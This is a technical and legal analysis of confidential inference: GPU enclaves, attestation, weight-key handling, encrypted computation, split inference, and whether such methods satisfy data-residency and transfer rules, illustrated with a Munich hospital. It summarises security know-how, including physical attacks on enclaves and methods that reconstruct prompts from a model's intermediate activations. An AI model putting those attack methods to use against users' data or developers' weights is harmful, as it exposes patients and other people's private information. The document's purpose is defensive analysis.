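Suppose an American developer sends its model to Munich, where a German company operates a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, the NVIDIA generation that includes the B200. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the hardware sets up an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds a design for handling the weights and their key. (Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.) Together they give this sequence:

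1. The server starts, and each GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The main processor, from Intel or AMD, creates a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, whose memory the operator cannot read. The hardware calculates a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software it loads.
2. The virtual machine and the GPUs agree on secret keys, which they use to encrypt the data that pass between them.
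3. The processor and the GPUs produce signed reports of which chips and software are running. This is attestation. A checking service compares the reports with reference values for approved versions.
4. The developer's key server examines the reports. If they are in order, it sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can open it.
5. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights from ordinary storage and decrypts them. It then encrypts them again for the trip to the GPUs, which decrypt them into a protected region of their own memory.
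6. The hospital's software checks the attestation reports too, and encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The operator's other machines pass the prompt along unread.
7. The GPUs compute the answer from plaintext weights and a plaintext prompt. The virtual machine encrypts the answer before sending it out. When the virtual machine shuts down, the hardware destroys its keys.

Encryption slows model loading but does not make it impractical. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a transfer rate of about 10 GB per second into one protected GPU. If eight GPUs each loaded at that rate in parallel, Mistral Large 4 (1.05 TB) would load in about 13 seconds.

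Attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual answers. A developer can require more frequent checks, as Google does for the connected edition of Gemini.

### Encrypted memory and guarded memory

The hardware protects the weights in different ways as they move through the server. Hopper is the NVIDIA generation before Blackwell.

| Place | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
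|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the virtual machine | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Connection between main processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Connections between GPUs | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |
| The GPU's own memory | Access-controlled, not encrypted | Access-controlled; accounts of encryption conflict |

With access control, the chip refuses requests from outside the enclave to read the memory, but the weights in the memory are still unencrypted. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing the theft of models from GPUs, explains that encrypting them there would slow every read. NVIDIA regards the H100's memory, which is in the same package as the processor, as safe from common physical attack tools.

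For Blackwell, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 encrypts its memory, while *CloakLM* finds that neither generation does. NVIDIA's own documents do not quite settle the matter. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the GPU decrypting data into secured memory before processing it, but they also mention keys for encrypting GPU memory. In its release notes, NVIDIA promises encryption between the GPU and "external video memory" in a single-GPU Blackwell mode, but this does not seem to describe the B200, whose memory is inside the package. A developer sending weights abroad to run on B200s should probably assume that the weights are in plaintext in the GPU's memory.

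The unencrypted connections between Hopper GPUs may matter for Gemini, because Google's connected edition runs on eight H200s, which use the Hopper design. These connections carry mostly intermediate results, so tapping them would expose the customer's data more directly than the weights.

An enclave on Blackwell can span up to eight GPUs, enough for a model the size of Mistral Large 4. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that Vera Rubin, the next generation, extends the protection to a whole rack.

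### Local processing and confidential processing

Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026) point out in *DICOMPUTE* that a local server can meet a data residency rule while its administrators can read everything on it. They distinguish residency from "execution confidentiality", which means that the people who run the machines cannot read the data during computation.

The Munich hospital could therefore buy inference in Frankfurt and still expose Mrs Keller's notes to the data centre's staff. If it sent the notes to an enclave in Ohio, the staff there should be unable to read them, but the transfer would break a rule that data stay in Germany. An enclave in Frankfurt could keep the notes hidden from staff and within Germany, but it would need a copy of the weights there.

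Attestation does not prove that processing is local, because the signed report identifies the chip and its software but not the building they are in. To verify the location, a customer would also need a trustworthy record of where each chip is installed.

### An enclave in the developer's country

Apple and Google already use this kind of protection for people's phones. An iPhone can send requests it cannot handle itself to Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the phone checks the servers' certificates, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The servers delete the data after answering, and they have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging.

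Apple also publishes the fingerprint of every version of the server software in a public log, which nobody can alter without detection. Phones send data only to servers running software listed in that log. Outside researchers can inspect the software for hidden ways of copying data.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for its Gemini models. The computers that receive and direct requests use enclaves on AMD processors. The models run on Google's own accelerators (TPUs), in a "hardened" platform that Google considers comparable to a typical enclave. Google's administrators cannot log in to these machines, even in an emergency.

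The security company NCC Group spent 100 working days reviewing the system for Google. In the resulting report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found strong protection against a dishonest employee, but concluded that Google as an organization could still get at users' data. A central Google system determines which servers are genuine, and Google could make it approve a modified server that sent copies of the data elsewhere. Google also designs the TPUs, and users have to trust whoever makes the hardware. The reviewers consider this unavoidable because computing on encrypted data is still far too slow for AI inference.

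A foreign ministry worries more about an American order to the whole company than about one dishonest employee, and Google's design does not protect against such an order. Apple's public log makes the order harder to carry out in secret, because the modified software's fingerprint would have to appear in the log before any phone would use the software. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a new fingerprint, so researchers might be slow to notice what had changed.

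In 2026 Apple extended its service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does not rely on confidential computing alone. It also keeps a permanent ledger of every machine in the service and, for any component that could leak users' data, requires at least two independent hardware vendors to vouch for the software. Requiring two vendors makes it harder for one company to cheat, but it would do little to reassure a European ministry if both were American.

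A hospital would need something comparable from a developer that serves organizations. Anthropic says it is researching and building confidential inference. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

The hospital's prompt would still cross the border even if the enclave in Ohio were perfect. That would break an export ban, and Vietnam would treat it as a transfer. Under the GDPR, the hospital might use the reasoning of *EDPS v SRB* to argue that the developer has no realistic means of reading the prompt. The regulator could reply that the enclave itself reads it, and that the developer or the chip maker might be able to change the enclave. NCC Group's finding about Google would support the regulator.

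The place where data is processed could also vary. Google describes the infrastructure behind its service as "globally distributed", which suits a phone user but not a hospital whose contract requires processing in Germany.

The developer also has a reason for caution, because it cannot look for misuse in prompts it cannot read. Anderson and colleagues describe an automatic filter that checks Gemini's answers inside the protected system, so some monitoring is possible. But investigators could not review a suspicious user's past conversations. Such a service would also be hard to combine with Anthropic's requirement to keep customers' Claude Fable 5 data for 30 days.

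### An enclave in the customer's country

Putting the enclave in Munich keeps the prompts in Germany, but the weights must then be protected from the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect developers to use enclaves to place models with cloud companies or in customers' own buildings without sharing the weights with either. Their report is a design guide and does not describe a working service.

Much depends on where the developer keeps the key:

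- The host may offer a key service of its own. This is the most convenient option, but the host could bypass the rules that control who may use the key. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could rewrite them.
- The developer can run a key server on its own machine, for example in California. The host then never controls the key, but the enclave has to reach the server over an outside network, and the developer has to check attestation reports without making a mistake.
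- The enclave can create the key and never release it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is difficult to build, because some enclaves have no permanent storage in which to keep a key.

A key server in California also lets the developer stop the model from restarting, which a German customer may see as another kill switch. The developer can keep the key server offline except when a model is starting, so thieves have less chance to misuse it. A disconnected site, such as an air-gapped Gemini installation, cannot use a remote key server.

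Both sides also have to trust the program inside the enclave, because it handles the weights and the prompts in readable form. A program built by the developer alone could send the hospital's prompts to California, and one built by the operator alone could save the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party inspect the source code. Each party can then compile the program separately and check that the results are identical.

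This arrangement could ease the conflict over administrator access in OpenAI for Germany, but SAP, Microsoft and OpenAI have not said that they will use enclaves this way.

If someone finds a flaw in the program, the developer must update it and stop releasing keys to the old version. Otherwise the operator could restart the old version, get the key and exploit the flaw. A thief could also copy the encrypted weights from storage and keep them in the hope of getting the key years later, though the model might be worth much less by then.

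Developers may find it hard to offer the same protection everywhere. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, each with a different security design. Good enclaves in Munich would not protect a model that the developer also ran on a weaker system in Mumbai.

The enclave does not reduce the number of copies of the weights abroad. The Munich site still holds a complete set, which is decrypted there every time the model starts.

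### What the protection costs

Slower inference is no longer a strong argument against enclaves. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with the enclave protection on and off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a similar comparison on the newer B300. The table gives the loss of throughput, meaning how much less text the GPUs produced per second with the protection on.

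| Test | Hardware | Model | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Mostly generating answers | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7 | Mostly generating answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 GPU | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion weights | Standard software without fixes | 35–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 GPUs | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 1,024-token prompts and answers | 2.0–7.5% |
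| NVIDIA | B300 GPUs | Qwen3.5 | 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token answers | 1.0–3.6% |

NVIDIA's results cover loads from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but in its own test the GPUs reached only 92.5 per cent at the worst load.

The GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed because the GPU works on plaintext. Most of the delay arises when the main processor gives the GPU a new task, which took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program to imitate one step of text generation, which required about 181 such tasks. With protection on, the step took 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the sequence in advance, so that the processor could start it with one command, the step took 4 per cent longer.

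Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a separate slowdown that grows with the amount of traffic. This is why the same model lost more speed on eight GPUs than on four.

At a 3 per cent loss, a site with 100 servers would need about three more to serve the same customers. At a 40 per cent loss it would need 67 more, so a developer has a strong reason to fix its software first. Neither test is independent, because NVIDIA sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They also measured only speed and explicitly left open whether the protection would withstand an attack.

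### When the host owns the machine

The security claim is weakest when the attacker controls the building. In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks", such as recording the traffic between the main processor and the GPU, among those NVIDIA's design should resist. They place "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope but do not say exactly where the line between the two falls.

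In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat protections of this kind on Intel and AMD processors. NVIDIA's enclaves depend on those processors, because the virtual machine that receives the weights runs on one of them. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to prevent such physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a customer renting a server in a well-guarded data centre, but it leaves a developer's weights poorly protected when the possible thief owns the server.

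Independent experts also have trouble checking the GPU's part of the protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, found that NVIDIA discloses too little about the protection's design for outsiders to judge easily whether it can withstand various attacks.

The industry's standard is partly economic. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic use, aims to make reading an enclave's contents unattractive or impractical for the machine's owner. An attack that needs a laboratory and several specialists could well be worthwhile for the weights of a frontier model, even if it might not be for one bank's questions about fees. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, expects the most capable models to give defenders a permanent advantage in software security, and warns that leaked weights would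 reverse it "overnight".

Weights are also harder than prompts to protect from an attack on a single server. Apple designed its system on the assumption that a skilled attacker might break into one server. It spreads requests across many servers and hides which user sent each one, so the attacker would see only a small and unpredictable share of prompts. Weights cannot be spread out this way while each server runs the whole model, so an attacker who breaks into any one server can copy all of them, and cancelling the key afterwards does not help.

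Apple and Google supplement their enclaves with physical security. Apple photographs the components of its servers in detail before sealing them, fits a tamper switch, and inspects the machines again when they reach the data centre, with an outside observer present. Google lists restricted data-centre access among its service's protections. A developer could set up similar inspections in Munich, but a host government could order the inspectors to leave.

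RAND's two highest security levels require an enclave that resists physical attacks. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its GPUs are designed to resist, so the GPUs alone do not seem to meet that requirement against a determined state. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposed buildings designed specifically to protect models from the most capable states, with strictly separated systems and links that carry data in only one direction.

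Enclaves are still useful against more common threats. They should stop a curious administrator in Munich, or a hacker who has taken over the operator's software, from copying the weights. Amazon, which already holds Claude's weights in India, would put its business at risk if its staff took servers apart, so the remaining risk of physical attack there may be acceptable. A developer that fears the host government still has to decide whether to send its best model, an older one or none.

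## Computing on encrypted data and dividing the model between countries

An enclave hides a prompt from the people who run a server, but the chip still works on plaintext, so the protection depends on the hardware being secure. Cryptographic methods avoid this weakness by letting a server in Ohio answer the Munich hospital's question without any part of the machine holding it in readable form. A simpler and much faster approach is to divide the model, running its first layers in Munich and the rest in Ohio.

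### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

Unlike an ordinary cipher, homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. If the hospital encrypts the number 5 and the server multiplies the encrypted number by a weight of 3, the hospital can decrypt the result with its key and get 15. Whoever runs the server knows the weight but learns neither the 5 nor the 15.

Recent systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs tens of thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. The server can add to the ciphertext, multiply it, or rotate it so that the numbers change places. The results are approximate. Each multiplication uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications. When none is left, the server has to refresh the ciphertext, a slow operation called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of about 19 milliseconds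 for one refresh on an H100. In that time, the eight-GPU server from the Mistral Large 4 example could read the weights for more than 20 tokens.

Secure multiparty computation hides a number by splitting it between several parties. The hospital could split 5 into two random-looking shares, 12 and −7, and give one to each of two servers. Each server multiplies its share by 3, and the results, 36 and −21, add up to 15. Neither server can work out the 5 alone, but they could if they colluded. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, because the servers have to exchange messages. Attention constantly requires such multiplications, because its queries and keys both come from the prompt.

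Some designs divide the weights into shares as well. A single share on a German server would be useless to a thief, but anyone who collected enough shares could rebuild the model.

### One masked layer

The two methods can be combined so that the server does most of its work on ordinary numbers. Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2020), in *Delphi*, proposed such a design for neural networks. Suppose one layer of the developer's model has the weight matrix

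W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]],

and the hospital wants to multiply it by its secret input x = (4, 5). Before the question even exists, the hospital picks a random mask, r = (7, 2), and sends it to the server under homomorphic encryption. The server multiplies the encrypted mask by W and returns the result, which the hospital decrypts to get Wr = (16, 6).

When the question arrives, the hospital adds the mask to its input and sends x + r = (11, 7) without encryption. The server calculates

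W(x + r) = (2·11 + 1·7, 0·11 + 3·7) = (29, 21).

The hospital subtracts the result it prepared earlier:

Wx = (29, 21) − (16, 6) = (13, 15).

This is the product the hospital wanted. The server has seen only (11, 7), which could equally be the input (1, 1) with the mask (10, 6). Real systems use whole numbers that start again from zero after a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that even an unusually large or small total reveals nothing about the input. The hospital also needs a new mask each time, because if it used one twice, the server could subtract one message from the other and learn how the two inputs differed.

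So far only the hospital's secret is safe. By choosing x = (1, 0), the hospital would get back (2, 0), the first column of W, and it could recover the whole matrix with two such questions. The team's *DELPHI* slides describe the solution, a second mask that belongs to the server, for example s = (3, 8). During the preparation, the hospital now receives Wr + s = (19, 14). Later the server calculates W(x + r) + s = (32, 29) and keeps it. The difference is still (13, 15), but each side holds only one of the two values needed to calculate it. They compute the next step of the model together, using a protocol that reveals neither side's value to the other.

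Masking works for much larger models if the customer does the other steps itself. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) used it with Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion weights. Work on the customer's side took 19 to 27 milliseconds per generated token, not counting the time to prepare the masks. The system converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changed a standard measure of prediction error by at most 0.04 per cent.

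Maverick assumes that the weights are public, so it would not suit the hospital and a frontier developer. It also needs a round trip to the server for each masked multiplication. The test used GPUs with a very fast direct connection, but between continents the round trips would add several seconds to each token. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a masked layer that also keeps the provider's weights secret, with an enclave handling the masks. This method gives exactly the same answers as ordinary inference, but it still sends masked data out of the enclave for every weight multiplication.

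### Why the other steps cost so much

In ordinary inference, matrix multiplication takes most of the computing. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) review 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and explain that, with cryptography, most of the computing goes to the non-linear steps between the matrix multiplications. One such step is softmax, which turns attention's comparisons into proportions. Multiplying hidden numbers by known weights takes relatively little computing.

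Softmax needs exponentials and a division, but CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server must approximate the exponential with a polynomial, a sum of powers. A short polynomial is enough for small numbers. At x = 0.1, 1 + x + x²/2 gives 1.105, which is correct to three decimal places. At x = 10 it gives 61, but the true value is about 22,000. Covering a wider range requires higher powers, which means more multiplications and more refreshes. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound under which the highest power needed grows in proportion to the width of the range.

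Language models are difficult in this respect because a few of their internal numbers are far larger than the rest. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces these outliers by putting fixed extra tokens in front of the prompt and by mixing the numbers in each list together so that one large value becomes many moderate ones.

In multiparty computation, each non-linear step takes several rounds of messages. Engineers can simplify these steps, but this may make the model worse. Delphi reports that removing many of them from an image-recognition network reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent, while replacing a carefully chosen subset with squaring kept the loss below 2 per cent.

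### What researchers have run

The table gives some of the best results for language models. The first four rows use homomorphic encryption. One of these, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on generating answers. The last two rows are multiparty systems, SIGMA (2024) and BumbleBee (2025), with figures that Das and colleagues collected. BumbleBee also uses some homomorphic encryption.

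| Source | Model size (weights) | Hidden input | Time | Hardware | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 7 billion | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 85 s for the prompt, then 33 s per token | 8 RTX 4090 GPUs | Encrypted input and output |
| Yu and colleagues | 8 billion | Whole prompt | Under 100 s per generated token | GPU | Encrypted input and output |
| Fan and colleagues | 8 billion | 128 tokens | 366 s for the prompt | 1 H100 | Encrypted input and output |
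| You and colleagues | 8 billion | 128 tokens | 85 s for the prompt, or 22 s on eight GPUs | 1 or 8 RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | Encrypted input and output |
| Das and colleagues, on SIGMA | 7 to 13 billion | Prompt and weights | 23–38 s per token, after preparation | GPUs | 12–19 GB per token, plus 255–419 GB of prepared keys per query |
| Das and colleagues, on BumbleBee | 7 billion | Prompt and weights | 832 s per token | Ordinary processors | 5.6 GB per token |

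The rows in the table do not form a ranking. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of systems in their review and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable. Park and colleagues timed one of the model's 32 blocks and multiplied by 32. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives BumbleBee's time as about eight minutes per token, while the table gives nearly fourteen. Averaging over a batch of queries can also make a system look faster. NEXUS, a homomorphic system from 2025, averages 52 seconds per token when it processes 32 queries together, but Das and colleagues estimate about 28 minutes per token for a single query.

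Encrypted inference has become faster quickly. Park et al. cite a 2025 system that took 295 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B on eight H100s. A system by You et al. took 25 seconds with the same model, number of tokens and type of GPU.

Ordinary inference is still much faster. A single H100 needs roughly 5 milliseconds per token to run Llama-3-8B, which is about the time it takes to read all the model's weights at two bytes each. Park and colleagues' system takes 33 seconds per token, so a 300-token reply would take two and three-quarter hours. Das and colleagues cite another review's estimate that homomorphic inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference.

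The models are also small. According to Das and colleagues, the largest conventional model anyone has run with full cryptographic protection is the 13-billion-weight model that SIGMA ran in 2024. Another system has run a mixture of experts with 16.4 billion weights, of which about 2.8 billion are active per token, and a third has run a 70-billion-weight model with only partial encryption. Mistral Large 4 is about 80 times the size of SIGMA's model. Nobody seems to have demonstrated these methods on a model a bank would choose for its quality today.

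Accuracy is less of an obstacle. You and colleagues found an error of about 0.035 per cent in the last layer's output, though this does not directly measure the quality of the answers. Park and colleagues simulated errors of the size they allow and saw no loss in how well the model predicted text, as Fan and colleagues report. *ENSI* (2025) found nearly the same accuracy as ordinary inference on three standard tests, but with a model of only 700 million weights.

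Encrypting only part of the prompt might help the hospital. It could send a long treatment guideline in plaintext, followed by Mrs Keller's details in the 128 encrypted tokens that Park and colleagues allow. Those tokens hold about 90 words, enough for her doctor's question but not for her medical history.

Distance slows multiparty computation more than homomorphic encryption. With homomorphic encryption, the hospital sends one encrypted message and waits for an encrypted reply, so crossing the Atlantic adds little to the total time. Multiparty systems exchange gigabytes over many rounds. *FuseFSS* (2026), a competitor to SIGMA, estimates its speed on a wide-area network with a 4-millisecond delay, but a signal takes about 70 milliseconds to travel from Munich to Ohio and back, even in a straight fibre.

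A hospital cannot adopt either method by itself. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that all these systems require the provider to run the protocol, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer this for their frontier models.

### Running the first layers in Munich

Split inference avoids the slow arithmetic of computing on encrypted data. A server at the hospital in Munich turns the prompt into tokens and runs the model's first layers on them. The text stays there, and the server sends the resulting list of numbers for each token to Ohio, where the developer's accelerators run the remaining layers.

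Each new token has to go through the layers in Munich before the servers in Ohio can continue, so every token adds a round trip across the Atlantic. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) uses speculative decoding to reduce the number of trips. The system predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together.

If Munich runs eight of a model's 80 layers, the developer has to export about a tenth of the layers' weights. Someone who stole them would not have a working model, but the developer would still have to protect those weights abroad. Homomorphic inference can also require exporting weights, though fewer of them. In Fan and colleagues' system, the customer itself uses the model's embedding table to look up the first list of numbers for each token. For Llama-3-8B, this table contains about half a billion of the eight billion weights.

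### Recovering the prompt

The developer may be able to work out the prompt from the numbers Munich sends, even though they look nothing like text, because it has its own copy of the layers that produced them. It can guess at the prompt, run the guess through those layers, compare the result with what Munich sent, and keep adjusting the guess until the two match. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes an attack of this kind that uses only the numbers the server receives in normal operation. The attack can succeed because two different prompts almost never produce the same intermediate numbers.

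The developer can recover the prompt by guessing one token at a time, because in most language models the numbers for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses this property to reconstruct prompts from the numbers in a model's last layer. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) instead trains a separate model to turn intermediate numbers back into text, using many prompts paired with their numbers.

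*LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) tested token recovery on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, split after its sixth layer. The attack recovered every token in a set of clinical notes, 65 per cent in computer code and 63 per cent in Wikipedia text. Simple guessing would have recovered between 3 and 20 per cent. The clinical notes followed a template, which made them easier to reconstruct than a doctor's free text. But even 63 per cent of the tokens in Mrs Keller's question could easily include her name, her age or her drug.

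Splitting a larger model at a deeper layer may not prevent prompts from being recovered. Some earlier research found that recovery became much harder with depth, but *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) challenges this. It recovered prompts of up to 4,112 tokens, and the texts it tested included medical conversations.

Defences try to remove information about the prompt while keeping what the later layers need. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, compressing each token's 768 numbers to between 64 and 256 still let the attacker recover an average of 19 to 69 per cent of tokens, depending on the set-up. A fixed random transformation reduced recovery to below simple guessing, but it also largely prevented the model from learning anything useful. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* tested added noise and found that an attacker could still reconstruct text very similar in meaning to the prompt,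 even when the noise had significantly damaged the model's answers.

Shuffling the numbers can also fail to protect the model's weights, which matters more to the developer. Das and colleagues mention a 2026 attack that recovered the weights of a model defended this way.

### Whether encrypted data have left the country

If the hospital sends Mrs Keller's encrypted data to Ohio, a copy is in the United States, though only the hospital can read it. Whether this counts as keeping the data in Germany depends on what the law protects.

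Vietnam's 2025 law, which treats encrypted personal data as personal data, is the clearest on this point. A hospital in Hanoi would have to file the same impact assessment for a homomorphically encrypted prompt as for an unencrypted one. China's data export rules probably cover encrypted data too, since a Chinese hospital could decrypt the data with its key.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) discussed encryption in its 2021 recommendations as a "supplementary measure" that an exporter adds to a legal ground such as standard contractual clauses. On this view, sending ciphertext abroad is still a transfer, but encryption may make it lawful. The board objected to ordinary cloud services where providers "require access to data in the clear" (quoted in Mondaq's *EDPB releases recommendations for supplementary measures for transfers of personal data*), but a server that computes on ciphertexts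 does not need that access.

*Schrems 2 final recommendations on supplementary measures*, a summary by the encryption company Seald, lists two related arrangements that the board did accept: storing encrypted data with a foreign provider that lacks the key, and split or multi-party processing. Homomorphic inference resembles the first, except that the provider also computes on the encrypted data. It is unclear whether any European regulator has ruled on homomorphic inference. The recommendations also came two years before the first multiparty run of a 7-billion-weight model.

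Under the board's conditions for multi-party processing, no party's share may be enough to reconstruct the data, and the parties must be in different jurisdictions whose authorities do not work together to combine the shares. The protocol must also withstand participants who actively cheat. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, only four are claimed to do this, while 55 rely on everyone following the protocol. *The Technical Fix for International Data Transfers a Word of Caution* (2023), published by Immuta, argued from the draft version that such processing does not easily justify analysing data abroad.

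The hospital could also rely on *EDPS v SRB*, since a developer without the key is even less likely to identify a patient than a recipient of pseudonymised data. But the same doubt about the transfer rules would remain.

Whether data can be read matters less under rules about where it is located. A rule that requires only a local copy lets even unencrypted data leave the country, while a strict export ban may forbid sending encrypted data too. It is uncertain how regulators in India, Russia and Saudi Arabia would treat computation on encrypted data, so a cautious bank would ask its regulator before relying on it.

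The legal case for split inference is much weaker. The board uses "split" processing to mean dividing data so that no recipient can reconstruct them, but the experiments above suggest that a developer often can reconstruct a prompt from intermediate numbers. If so, the developer could identify Mrs Keller, and the numbers are probably personal data when the developer holds them. The hospital would then need the same legal ground as for sending her notes in plaintext, and regulators do not seem to have said otherwise.
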